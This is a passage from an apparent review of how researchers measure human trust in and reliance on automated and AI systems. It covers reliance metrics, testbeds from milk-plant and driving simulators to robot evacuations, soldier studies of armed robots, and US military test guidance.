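To calculate this for the driver, the tester needs to know what could have helped the driver choose. Suppose that 60 of the 85 disagreements involve photographs taken at night, and the car is right in 54 of them. The other 25 involve daylight photographs, and the car is right in only 6. Someone who knew these rates would follow the car on the night photographs and their own judgment on the daylight ones. They would be right in 54 + 19 = 73 disagreements, and in 173 of the 200 cases overall.

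| Strategy | Name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow whichever is better overall, here the car | Rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | 80.0% |
| Follow the car at night and the driver by day | Rational benchmark, $R$ | 86.5% |
| Follow the car only as often as the driver did, but in the best cases | Mis-reliant rational benchmark, $R^m$ | 83.3% |
| What the driver did | Behavioural performance, $B$ | 78.5% |

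The rational person follows the car in 60 of the 85 disagreements, or 70.6%. The driver followed it in 52, and so under-relied on it by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though the over-reliance rate under the traditional view is 62.5%.

The third row gives the best expected result for someone who switches exactly 52 times. They would make all 52 switches on night photographs, where they can expect to be right 90% of the time, for 46.8 right answers. On average, they would also get 0.8 of the remaining 8 night photographs and 19 of the daylight ones right. That makes 66.6 right answers on the 85 disagreements. Including the 100 cases that both got right, overall accuracy is 83.3%.

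Guo and colleagues then split the driver's shortfall into two losses, each as a share of what a rational person could gain from combining the two sets of answers:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{3.2}{6.5}\approx0.49$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{4.8}{6.5}\approx0.74$$

The driver loses 3.2 percentage points by following the car too rarely and another 4.8 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Telling the driver how often the car is right overall would mainly reduce the first loss, but telling them that it is good at night and poor in daylight could reduce both.

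This separation changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a US law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it lowered their performance much more. Making people more cautious overall would therefore have achieved little.

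The same method can show that an experiment left people almost no room to improve on the AI. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by considering their own answer as well as the AI's. So no explanation could have helped participants do much better than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This is true of the reliance level, which depends only on how often people follow the AI, but not of the framework as a whole. Someone who follows the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases will have a large discrimination loss.

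Estimating the rational benchmark is a bigger difficulty. If every case is unique, a computer can match each one to its known outcome and choose correctly every time, which no person could have done in advance. Guo and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit and get a lower limit by grouping similar cases, much as the tester did with night and daylight. They used the upper limit for their main reanalyses and report that the lower one supported the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that people choose one of the two answers, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates that fall in between.

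### Scoring with hindsight

Suppose the driver follows the car on a night photograph, knowing that it is right in 90% of such disagreements, but this time it is wrong. Under all three views, the decision would count as an error, although following the car was sensible. Fok and Weld, whose work Guo and colleagues build on, call reliance scored in this way outcome-graded. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, where a decision is judged by how well the person and the AI could be expected to perform.

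The objection is right that a perfect score is the wrong target. Even the rational person in the example gives up 6 right answers at night and keeps 6 wrong ones by day. Their RAIR is 54/60, or 90%, and their RSR is 19/25, or 76%. The traditional view also counts the 15 shared mistakes they repeat, so their over-reliance rate is 21/40, or 52.5%. A tester who saw only that figure might send this person for retraining. Schemmer and colleagues likewise call perfect scores a theoretical goal, since nobody can detect random errors.

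Hindsight is much less of a problem when researchers compare groups. If two groups judge the same photographs with different displays, both face the same misleading cases, so a difference in RSR still shows which display led people to keep more right answers. But it would be unfair to use a single outcome to decide whether a driver was careless.

Strategy grading also requires outcome data. The tester knows that the car is right in 90% of disagreements at night only because someone checked the road surface in those cases. The two approaches therefore need much the same data, including a known correct answer for each case, which many open-ended tasks lack.

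### Does deciding first change the decision?

Outside the laboratory, people rarely write down an answer before they see a system's advice. Having to do so might make them think harder about the case. It might also make them reluctant to change their answer, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. Some of the reluctance seen in two-step experiments could therefore come from the protocol.

Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's recommendation straight away, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results, the group that decided first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have brought people closer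 to the right overall level of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

The effect may depend on the task. Cabitza and Campagner compared several protocols for combining clinicians' decisions with AI support and found that none was best for all four tasks they studied: reading MRI scans, X-rays, endoscopy images and ECGs. A hospital therefore can't assume that results from a two-step experiment will hold if its doctors see the AI's answer first.

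Researchers still need the first decision, because they can't calculate RAIR or RSR without it. They can instead have participants complete all the cases alone and then go through them again with the AI, a design Guo and colleagues use to illustrate their framework. This puts some time between a person's first answer and the advice, although participants may remember some of the cases. Testers can also show the advice immediately to a separate group. If both groups' final answers are about equally accurate and match the AI's about equally often, deciding first probably made little difference.

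Neither design works well for decisions that people must make in a few seconds. A driver who gets an ice warning at speed has no time to record an opinion first, and cannot drive onto the same patch of ice again as if for the first time.

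## Testbeds built on simulators, robots and vehicles

Testers build testbeds mainly for control. A simulator, unlike a real road, can show every participant the same patch of ice at the same speed and in the same light. But the testbeds that are easiest to control may be the least useful for learning how people behave in danger.

### What a trust testbed needs

The definition of trust and the methods for scoring reliance together imply six requirements:

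- The participant has something at stake, such as money, points or time, and can lose it if the system fails.
- The participant can't be certain whether the system will succeed this time.
- The participant has a real option not to rely on the system, and knows it.
- The experimenter knows how reliable the system is and can change it.
- The testbed records what the participant does as well as what they say.
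- The experimenter can repeat the same events with other people, and so can other laboratories.

Suppose participants in a driving simulator start with $20 and lose $5 for each crash. On steep bends, the automated driver crashes 10% of the time and the participants crash 4% of the time. Each bend costs an average of $0.50 with the automation on and $0.20 with it off, so leaving it on is a mistake. If the experimenter cuts the automation's crash rate to 1%, its average cost falls to $0.05 and taking over becomes the mistake. Participants who start delegating after this change are adjusting their reliance to the car's reliability. If the simulator had no steering wheel, everyone would "rely" on the car in both conditions and the tester would learn nothing. (Nobody would sell a car that crashed on one steep bend in ten, and such artificial failure rates can distort results.)

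The building or software must let participants choose not to rely on the system, and participants must also believe they have that choice. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) point out in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an observer may interpret a choice as trust when the person felt they had no alternative.

Creating stakes is also harder than it seems. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze and could choose to follow a robot guide. Some could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, they reported less trust, but the number who chose to follow it through a second maze fell by only 30%. Their comments suggested that they thought a bad guide was better than none.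 Others received no bonus but were told to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Among them, the number who followed the robot fell by 50%, about as much as reported trust. The imagined emergency seems to have influenced people's choices more than the bonus did, although a larger bonus might have had the same effect.

### A simulated milk plant

One of the most influential trust testbeds is a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments that used it. Operators could control the plant's pump by hand or leave it on automatic, and the researchers could make the pump or its display work badly. After each session, operators rated their trust in the pump.

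Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less closely they watched it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent automatic component of the same plant, so in this simulation the "contagion" that Razin and Alexander warn about did not spread beyond the faulty component.

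Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use, whereas the average correlation in Patton's review was only .15. One plausible reason is that operators in Muir and Moray's simulated plant could freely choose whether to use the machine and had repeated experience with it, so their trust could have a greater effect on what they did.

The plant is also one of the few trust testbeds that another laboratory has rebuilt to check the original result. Muir and Moray had asked which belief about a machine best predicts overall trust in it: predictability (it behaves consistently), dependability (the machine as a whole can be relied on) or faith (it will cope with situations nobody has seen yet). They found that faith was the best predictor at first, later dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the order they had expected.

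In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the plant and repeated the procedure with 12 male students in Japan. Dependability was the best predictor from the beginning and generally remained so. Lee attributes the difference partly to people's greater familiarity with automation since the original study. In a published replication with undergraduates, operators also preferred automatic control, whereas the original operators had more often used manual control. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) judged the failure to replicate serious enough to attempt the experiment again.

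Either a change in society or chance could explain the discrepancy. If people rate predictability, dependability and faith similarly, small differences determine which one predicts trust best, and 12 people are too few to establish the order. The failed replication therefore casts doubt on the claim about how trust develops, but it has much less bearing on the simpler finding that operators switch off a pump they distrust.

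### Several tasks at once

In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which NASA released in the early 1990s, participants do tasks modelled on the work of an aircraft crew. They watch gauges and warning lights, keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, retune radios on request and switch pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. Researchers can automate some of these tasks and make the automation fail at chosen moments.

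The MATB gives participants a stake without using money, because checking the automated gauges takes time away from the joystick. Constant checking leads to poor tracking, but participants who never check will miss the failures. The design's weakness is that a heavy workload also gives people a reason to delegate, as it did for the army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' experiment, so the experimenter has to keep the workload constant while changing the automation's reliability.

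### Rescue missions with drones and ground robots

The machines in both of these simulations do what they are set to do, but newer testbeds put people in teams with several machines that appear to make their own decisions. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a participant spends an hour searching houses for bombs, enemies and survivors with two subteams, each consisting of a drone and a ground vehicle. A machine makes a serious mistake at a planned time, about 10, 30 or 50 minutes into the mission. For example, the participant learns that it missed a bomb and that civilians died.

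The testbed collects all three families of trust measure during the same mission.

| Measure | When | What counts as higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-item questionnaire | Before, halfway through and after | Higher scores |
| One question about each machine and the whole team | Every 10 minutes | Higher ratings |
| Response to a machine's request for help | At each request | Accepting it |
| Opening a machine's performance statistics | Throughout | Doing so less often |
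| Telling a machine to work faster or more carefully | Throughout | Doing so less often |
| Time taken to answer a machine's message | At each message | Answering more slowly |
| Heart activity and skin conductance | Throughout | Less arousal |

Some of these interpretations conflict. If a ground vehicle that has just missed a bomb asks for help and the participant agrees at once, accepting the request counts as a sign of trust, but answering quickly counts as a sign of distrust. The participant may have hurried because they no longer believed the vehicle could cope alone. Ficke and colleagues plan to check the behavioural measures against the questionnaires, which should reveal a measure that has been interpreted backwards. This check can't show that behaviour measures trust better when the two disagree, because it treats the questionnaire as correct.

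Studying teamwork also conflicts with studying trust. Ficke and colleagues wanted participants to depend on their teammates, so only the ground vehicles can clear rubble and only the drones can reach rooftops. A participant who distrusts the drones can't search the roofs themselves and can only ignore the drones and do worse. Using a drone is therefore weaker evidence of trust than an operator's choice to leave the milk pump on automatic.

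This work is part of a project called MATTER. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab developed the testbed in commercial game software with researchers from Florida Tech, and the US Air Force paid for it. In one study, participants who saw a machine fail described changes in their emotions, their judgement of the situation and their behaviour. They spoke more about losing trust when their trust in the failed machine had fallen further. This match between what people said and their ratings is reassuring about the measures, but it adds little to what is known about trust. In talks on the more useful question of how far distrust of one machine spreads to others, the same group reports that it depends on the make-up of the team.

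### DARPA's Minecraft teams

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). As part of it, researchers at Arizona State University recorded 1,160 games of Minecraft, a video game in which players move through a world of blocks. According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), these recordings are the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI.

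In the main experiments, three people searched a damaged virtual building for casualties. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 2* tested whether AI could infer what the players were thinking and predict what they would do, and produced about 2,100 files and 300 gigabytes of data. Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe the next experiment in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*. In it, AI advisers used survey answers and players' behaviour to decide when to give advice. The aim was to improve the team's motivation, coordination and score.

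ASIST mainly tested how well AI understands people. According to Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, DARPA's stated goal was AI that can "infer the goals and beliefs of human partners" and predict what they will need. Researchers can still use the recordings to measure how often players follow an adviser's suggestions. Judging whether players should have followed them would be much harder, because there is no ground truth for a suggestion such as "check in with your teammate".

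### The trust fall

In 2016, researchers at Stanford University and Renault built a driving version of the trust fall, a team-building exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch them. They put 42 people in a full-vehicle simulator, half with a more capable automated driver and half with a less capable one. Participants first went through five events that showed them what their car could do. On a road without lane markings, for example, the more capable automated driver kept driving, while the less capable one shut down and left the participant to drive. For the "fall", another car cut in sharply. The researchers had made a collision impossible, and they counted it as a sign of trust if the participant did nothing.

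Thirty of the 42 participants (71%) took evasive action: 17 of the 21 with the less capable car and 13 of the 21 with the more capable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The text of the write-up gives the number who trusted the more capable car as 13, but its table and overall total both imply 8.) Scores on items adapted from the Jian scale didn't differ significantly either, so neither the test nor the questionnaire detected the difference in capability built into the cars.

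After the event, participants also said whether they had expected the car to handle it.

| What participants said they had expected | Did nothing | Took action |
|---|---|---|
| The car would handle it | 2 | 15 |
| They would have to take control | 10 | 15 |

People who said they had expected the car to cope took action more often (88%) than people who said they had expected to take over (60%). The researchers see this mismatch between what people said and what they did as a reason to measure behaviour separately. But the result is hard to reconcile with treating inaction as a sign of trust, because the people who expected the car to cope should then have been less likely to act.

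A simpler explanation is that most drivers brake by reflex when a car cuts in front of them, whatever they think of the automation. Participants also answered after seeing what happened, which may have changed what they remembered expecting. A slower hazard, such as a lorry drifting towards the lane over ten seconds, would give people time to decide, so their trust would be more likely to affect the result.

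### Taking back control in Iowa

The University of Iowa has a much more elaborate simulator, with a whole car inside a moving dome so that drivers feel it brake and turn. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues gave 20 people two half-hour drives in it. One automated system handled roadworks, missing lane lines and sharp curves by itself, while the other prompted the person to take over, ten seconds before each of these. While the car drove itself, participants answered trivia questions on a tablet and could earn a $15 bonus for a good score.

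Schwarz and colleagues used comfort ratings as a stand-in for trust. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7 at 18 points, counting a practice drive. Some were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable and then levelled off, and others were still becoming more comfortable during the last drive. Ratings after each drive did not differ significantly between the more and less capable systems.

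The experiment doesn't show that drivers are indifferent to what their car can do, because with 20 participants it could have missed a moderate effect. The less capable car also never failed without warning, and nobody came close to a crash, so participants may have been right to feel comfortable in both cars. Comfort is also an imperfect substitute for trust, since someone can feel at ease in a car because the seat is good and the road is empty.

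The measurements of behaviour are more useful. After an ordinary takeover warning, drivers took control in 4.1 seconds on average, but their eyes often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. Schwarz and colleagues estimate that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they seem to have regained control. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 440 to 730 metres in that time. A driver who has trusted the car enough to stop watching the road therefore can't make up for it just by taking the wheel.

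### Following a robot out of a fire

Participants in a simulator know they are safe. A group at Georgia Tech tried to create a more convincing danger by filling a corridor with artificial smoke. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, unaware that a hidden researcher was steering it. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, while for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers were reading an article behind a closed door, the smoke set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had used to enter.

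Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 volunteers saw different kinds of failure. In R&D World (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of all 42 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues later reported that 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure followed or stood by the robot, as did all 13 who had not, which is one more person than in Robinette's count. Some people followed the robot's directions even when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

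The researchers called this overtrust. The term is reasonable because the robot had shown that it could get lost, and participants had a familiar way out marked with exit signs. Most said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they followed the robot anyway. 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it.

Wagner and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the results show trust in the robot. People may have reasoned afterwards that they must have trusted the robot because they followed it. Some thought the smoke was part of the experiment or didn't feel in immediate danger, so they had little at stake. Many never noticed the exit sign and looked only at the robot. If so, they weren't choosing the robot over the marked exit, and by Wagner and colleagues' own standard the situation didn't test their trust.

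People can also do what a robot asks without trusting it. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in.

The virtual version of the fire makes the result harder to interpret. The same researchers ran a similar scenario on a computer screen, in which a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting and then offered help in an emergency. Far fewer people followed the robot after this bad start, the opposite of what the staged fire suggested about how a robot's mistakes affect people. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers should back up simulated evacuations with physical ones for this kind of reason. That seems right, although a staged fire is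 still a simulation, because ethical rules prevent researchers from putting anyone in real danger.

Later experiments suggest that whether people follow a robot depends heavily on the set-up. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues had a remotely driven robot lead people to a distant, unfamiliar exit after a smoke alarm. The robot had made no mistakes, and 12 of 14 people (86%) followed it, no more than the 93% who had stayed with the faulty robot in Georgia. The groups are too small and the buildings too different for a close comparison, but the figures fit the idea that people follow a robot guide by default. This default is easy to override, though. When *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) added a simulated crowd running towards another exit, most people followed the crowd.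 Wagner also cites the only other team known to have tested a physical evacuation robot with people by 2021. Only about 12% of evacuees followed that team's robot.

The Georgia experiment is strong evidence that people may follow a bad robot in an emergency, but weak evidence that they trusted it. A building's owner should worry about the behavior whatever its cause. In a better test of trust, researchers would point out the marked exit to everyone before the alarm and ask how likely the robot would be to lead them to safety. They would also include a group who saw only a cardboard arrow pointing to the back exit. If as many people followed the arrow as followed the robot, the result would have little to do with robots.

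### A robot with no hidden operator

Experimenters often control a robot secretly so that they can decide exactly when it fails. This Wizard-of-Oz method leaves out the unplanned errors of a real autonomous system, such as mishearing a question and answering a different one.

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people work with a small, autonomous talking robot to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. In the first puzzle, the talking robot alone had the information participants needed, and it answered only yes-or-no questions. In the second, they could ask it for help or manage without it. For some participants, the robot was responsive, offering encouragement and suggestions when it inferred that they were struggling. For the others, it was neutral and mostly waited for questions.

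In five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges and conversation broke down. Among the other 24 participants, those with the responsive robot averaged 67 out of 100 on one trust questionnaire, compared with 39 for those with the neutral robot. On another questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. The group with the responsive robot did not solve the puzzles significantly more accurately.

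The responsive robot also gave useful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, and gave fewer unhelpful replies. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been warranted. Because the encouragement and the better help came together, the experiment can't separate their effects, so it doesn't show that kind words alone can make people trust a robot more than it deserves.

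Excluding the failed conversations also affects the results. With those sessions excluded, the responsive robot's advantage was about 15 points on the first questionnaire and 13 on the second, in a statistical model that adjusted for people's earlier attitudes to robots. With all 29 sessions included, the advantage fell to about 7 points on both questionnaires, and both plausible ranges included zero. Heron and Lau acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the effect. A researcher studying encouragement has reason to exclude sessions in which nobody could hear any, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the robot should look at the full sample because its patients will also have conversations that fail.

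This experiment is more realistic but less controlled, because Heron and Lau could not set how often the robot failed or make it fail at the same moment for every participant. Participants all received the same $15 gift card regardless of how well they performed.

### Watching an autopilot in air combat

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) studied pilots in a fighter cockpit, the most realistic physical setting among these studies. The pilots flew live aerial combat manoeuvres in which simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, and they had to divide their attention between the autopilot and other combat tasks. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how they held their heads, and their workload, task performance and trust.

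Pilots flew with and without a system intended to direct their attention to the right place at the right time. With the system, they did their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

The pilots performed better with less effort, but their increased trust is an improvement only if the autopilot was reliable enough to justify it. To test this, a tester would have to vary the autopilot's reliability and check whether pilots' trust and gaze changed with it. Reliability is easy to vary in the milk plant, but doing so in a fighter aircraft would be dangerous.

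### Comparing the testbeds

The ratings of control, realism and cost below are rough judgements based on each testbed's design, equipment and staffing. Control means how precisely experimenters can set what the system does and when it fails.

| Testbed | Control | Realism | Cost | Public availability | Reuse by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk plant | High | Low | Low | Published description | Rebuilt, with conflicting results |
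| MATB | High | Low | Low | Free software | Widespread |
| MATTER search and rescue | High | Medium | Medium | Published descriptions | Mostly papers by its developers |
| ASIST | Medium | Medium | High | Public data | Yes, mainly to study teamwork and dialogue |
| Trust fall | High | Medium | Medium | Published procedure | Possible in other driving simulators |
| Iowa driving simulator | High | Medium to high | High | Published procedure; the equipment is in Iowa | Needs a comparable simulator |
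| Staged fire | Medium | High | Medium | Published procedure | Follow-ups mostly from the same researchers |
| Robot with no hidden operator | Low | Medium to high | Low | Published procedure | Too new to judge |
| Fighter cockpit | Medium | High | Very high | Published description | Too new to judge |

None of these testbeds has become a shared benchmark for trust, meaning a fixed task that many laboratories run with the same faults and measures so that they can compare scores. Among the software, the MATB comes closest, but each laboratory decides which tasks to automate, how often the automation fails and how to measure trust, so two MATB experiments may share little besides the interface. Among the datasets, ASIST comes closest. Other researchers have already labelled some of its recordings for emotion and types of speech, but its tasks were not designed to show whether players trusted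 the AI too much or too little.

New fields also tend to build their own testbeds. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), for example, recommends human-in-the-loop testbeds for working out how people and spacecraft should share authority. Separate testbeds make sense for designers, because a spacecraft controller's job is very different from a dairy operator's. But if controllers appear to calibrate their trust better than drivers do, researchers can't tell whether the difference is real or comes from the testbeds.

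Researchers could create a benchmark with existing technology by agreeing on one MATB scenario, with a published schedule of failures, an unaltered questionnaire and a forecast of how often the automation will succeed. Each laboratory could run that scenario alongside its own experiment. If a group's participants over-trusted both the standard automation and the group's own robot, the robot would be less likely to be the cause of the over-trust.

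Such a benchmark would make results comparable, but not realistic. People abandoned the robot guide on a screen but followed it through smoke, so a result from a desk may not hold in an emergency. Testers who need to know what people do under physical threat still have to run more realistic tests, as armies do when they take soldiers and robots into field exercises.

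## Soldiers' trust in armed robots and US military test guidance

Armed forces test trust because operators who trust a weapon too much may let it kill people on their own side. The best-known example involves the Patriot, a US air-defence system that can identify and engage targets by itself while a crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles.

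Razin and Alexander, who draw on a British government report about the Tornado and on John Hawley's work on the Patriot, write that the crews had time to examine the tracks and realise that they weren't missiles. The crews could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight, but they did neither because their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information. Razin and Alexander add that many other factors contributed, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

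The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war, which gave the crews some grounds for confidence but was poor evidence that the system could recognise friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. In the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. If the system mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, a test with 500 flights would have a 95% chance of showing no such mistake, while 20,000 sorties would produce two on average. Testers could still have planted a false missile track to see how crews reacted.

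A Patriot failure in 1991, which people sometimes confuse with these incidents, is evidence about the system's trustworthiness but not about over-trust. An Iraqi missile killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and the Patriot never engaged it. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

A crew can correct a weapon's mistake only if there is time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives missile defence as an example of human oversight that may not work, because operators may have too little time to respond or may "blindly trust (or refuse to trust)" the system. If Razin and Alexander are right about 2003, better-calibrated trust could have saved the aircraft. With only a few seconds to decide, however, the crews would have needed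 a change in the system's design more than a change in how much they trusted it.

### The soldier studies

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), in which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute is a partner. GovCIO's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* describes its purpose as helping the armed forces evaluate military systems that use AI. As part of this work, Mezzacappa and colleagues, at a US Army laboratory, collected data on trust in armed robots from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry. (An abstract by Mezzacappa and colleagues gives "over 80", roughly the total for the four settings it lists.)

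| Setting | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Played out two attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live drops and heard why some had failed | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot | After using them |
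| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks with simulated munitions | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, then after using the machine |

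The researchers used earlier events to design later ones. They built the virtual environment from the terrain in the table-top exercise and included mistakes that people and machines had made in live exercises. This is a good way to choose failures for a simulator because soldiers have already encountered them in the field. The team also spent a month with units, from before their training until after the mock battles. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators and clipped cameras to the operators' uniforms.

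The live-fire event came closest to a controlled experiment on calibration. Mezzacappa and colleagues divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with varying success, so they could have checked whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to align its sights and complete a round of practice.

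The drone breakdowns are more direct evidence about the drones' reliability than about soldiers' trust, although Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point on Soldier trust". It would be sensible for soldiers to lose trust after seeing the drones break, and any who still gave them top marks would probably be trusting them too much. To learn anything about trust, the researchers need the soldiers' ratings from before and after the breakdowns.

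Their 2025 paper gives no trust scores from the six settings. They were still collecting and analysing data, and expected future funding for CaTE to support the full analysis. The studies therefore offer methods for measuring soldiers' trust, but don't yet show whether soldiers trust armed robots too much or too little.

The settings will be hard to compare even when the scores are available. If trust is lower at the live-fire event than at the table-top exercise, the cause could be the danger, the different soldiers, the different machines or changes the team made to its methods along the way. The most informative data may come from 11 members of one platoon in the force-on-force exercise. They trained with the drone, used it in the mock battles and rated their trust throughout, so each soldier's ratings can be compared with that soldier's earlier ones.

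### A questionnaire for the battlefield

Mezzacappa and colleagues used published trust questionnaires but wrote their own as well, because developers had validated the existing ones mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience, and general statements about dependability leave out much of what matters in battle. With advice from experienced soldiers at the West Point military academy, the team wrote items about whether a machine would stay concealed, provide covering fire, protect a unit's flank and avoid killing friendly troops. In some items, soldiers had to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier).

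Comparing the robot with a fellow soldier is realistic, because the alternative to sending a robot is often to send a person. But a soldier who joins a better platoon may start to prefer their comrades to the robot without thinking any less of the robot, so a tester would also need a rating of the robot alone.

The team ran a factor analysis on answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event. It produced four factors:

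1. Whether the machine works and follows the mission plan
2. Whether it is negligent or dangerous
3. How it compares with a soldier
4. An "odd outcome", in which positive questions about trust had negative loadings

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot would hide well but shoot badly has no good answer to a question that asks about both.

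The negative loadings may be less of a problem than they seem, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. If every trust question loads negatively on the fourth factor, the researcher can reverse the factor's sign and call it trust. It would be more worrying if similar questions loaded in opposite directions, or if the reversed factor showed that soldiers who trusted a machine more also thought it worked less well. The paper doesn't report the loadings, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

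The small sample is a clearer weakness. The three events had 67 participants in total, which is enough for a questionnaire with only six items if there should be ten people per initial item, the guideline the HRI Scale Database applies. Repeated answers from the same soldier aren't independent, so they don't make up for the small sample. The researchers also combined answers about different machines, so some of the factors may reflect differences between a drone and a four-legged robot rather than different parts of trust. They plan to revise the questionnaire and should test the new version on other soldiers.

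### What US test guidance requires

A programme that tests such a weapon for the US military must follow some documents and may choose whether to follow others. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the department's instructions and manuals set requirements, and guidebooks support them with more detail. Five documents published in 2024 and 2025 deal with trust or a closely related concept.

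| Document | Date | Binding? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on human operators from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Spring 2024 | No | Planning tests of people working with AI |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Yes | Testing AI and autonomous systems under realistic conditions |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | No | Testing AI during development |
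| CaTE guidebook | April 2025 | No | Developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | No | Testing complete autonomous systems during development |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises a test framework from the CDAO, the Pentagon office responsible for adopting AI. Under the framework, testers should measure soldiers' trust across operational conditions and compare it with how well the system performs. This is a better aim than "building trust in AI-enabled systems", which is how CDAO (2024) described the purpose of its test frameworks, because testers should not build trust in a drone that keeps breaking. The framework also recommends combining behavioural tests, surveys and interviews, and assessing training on ordinary soldiers instead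 of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

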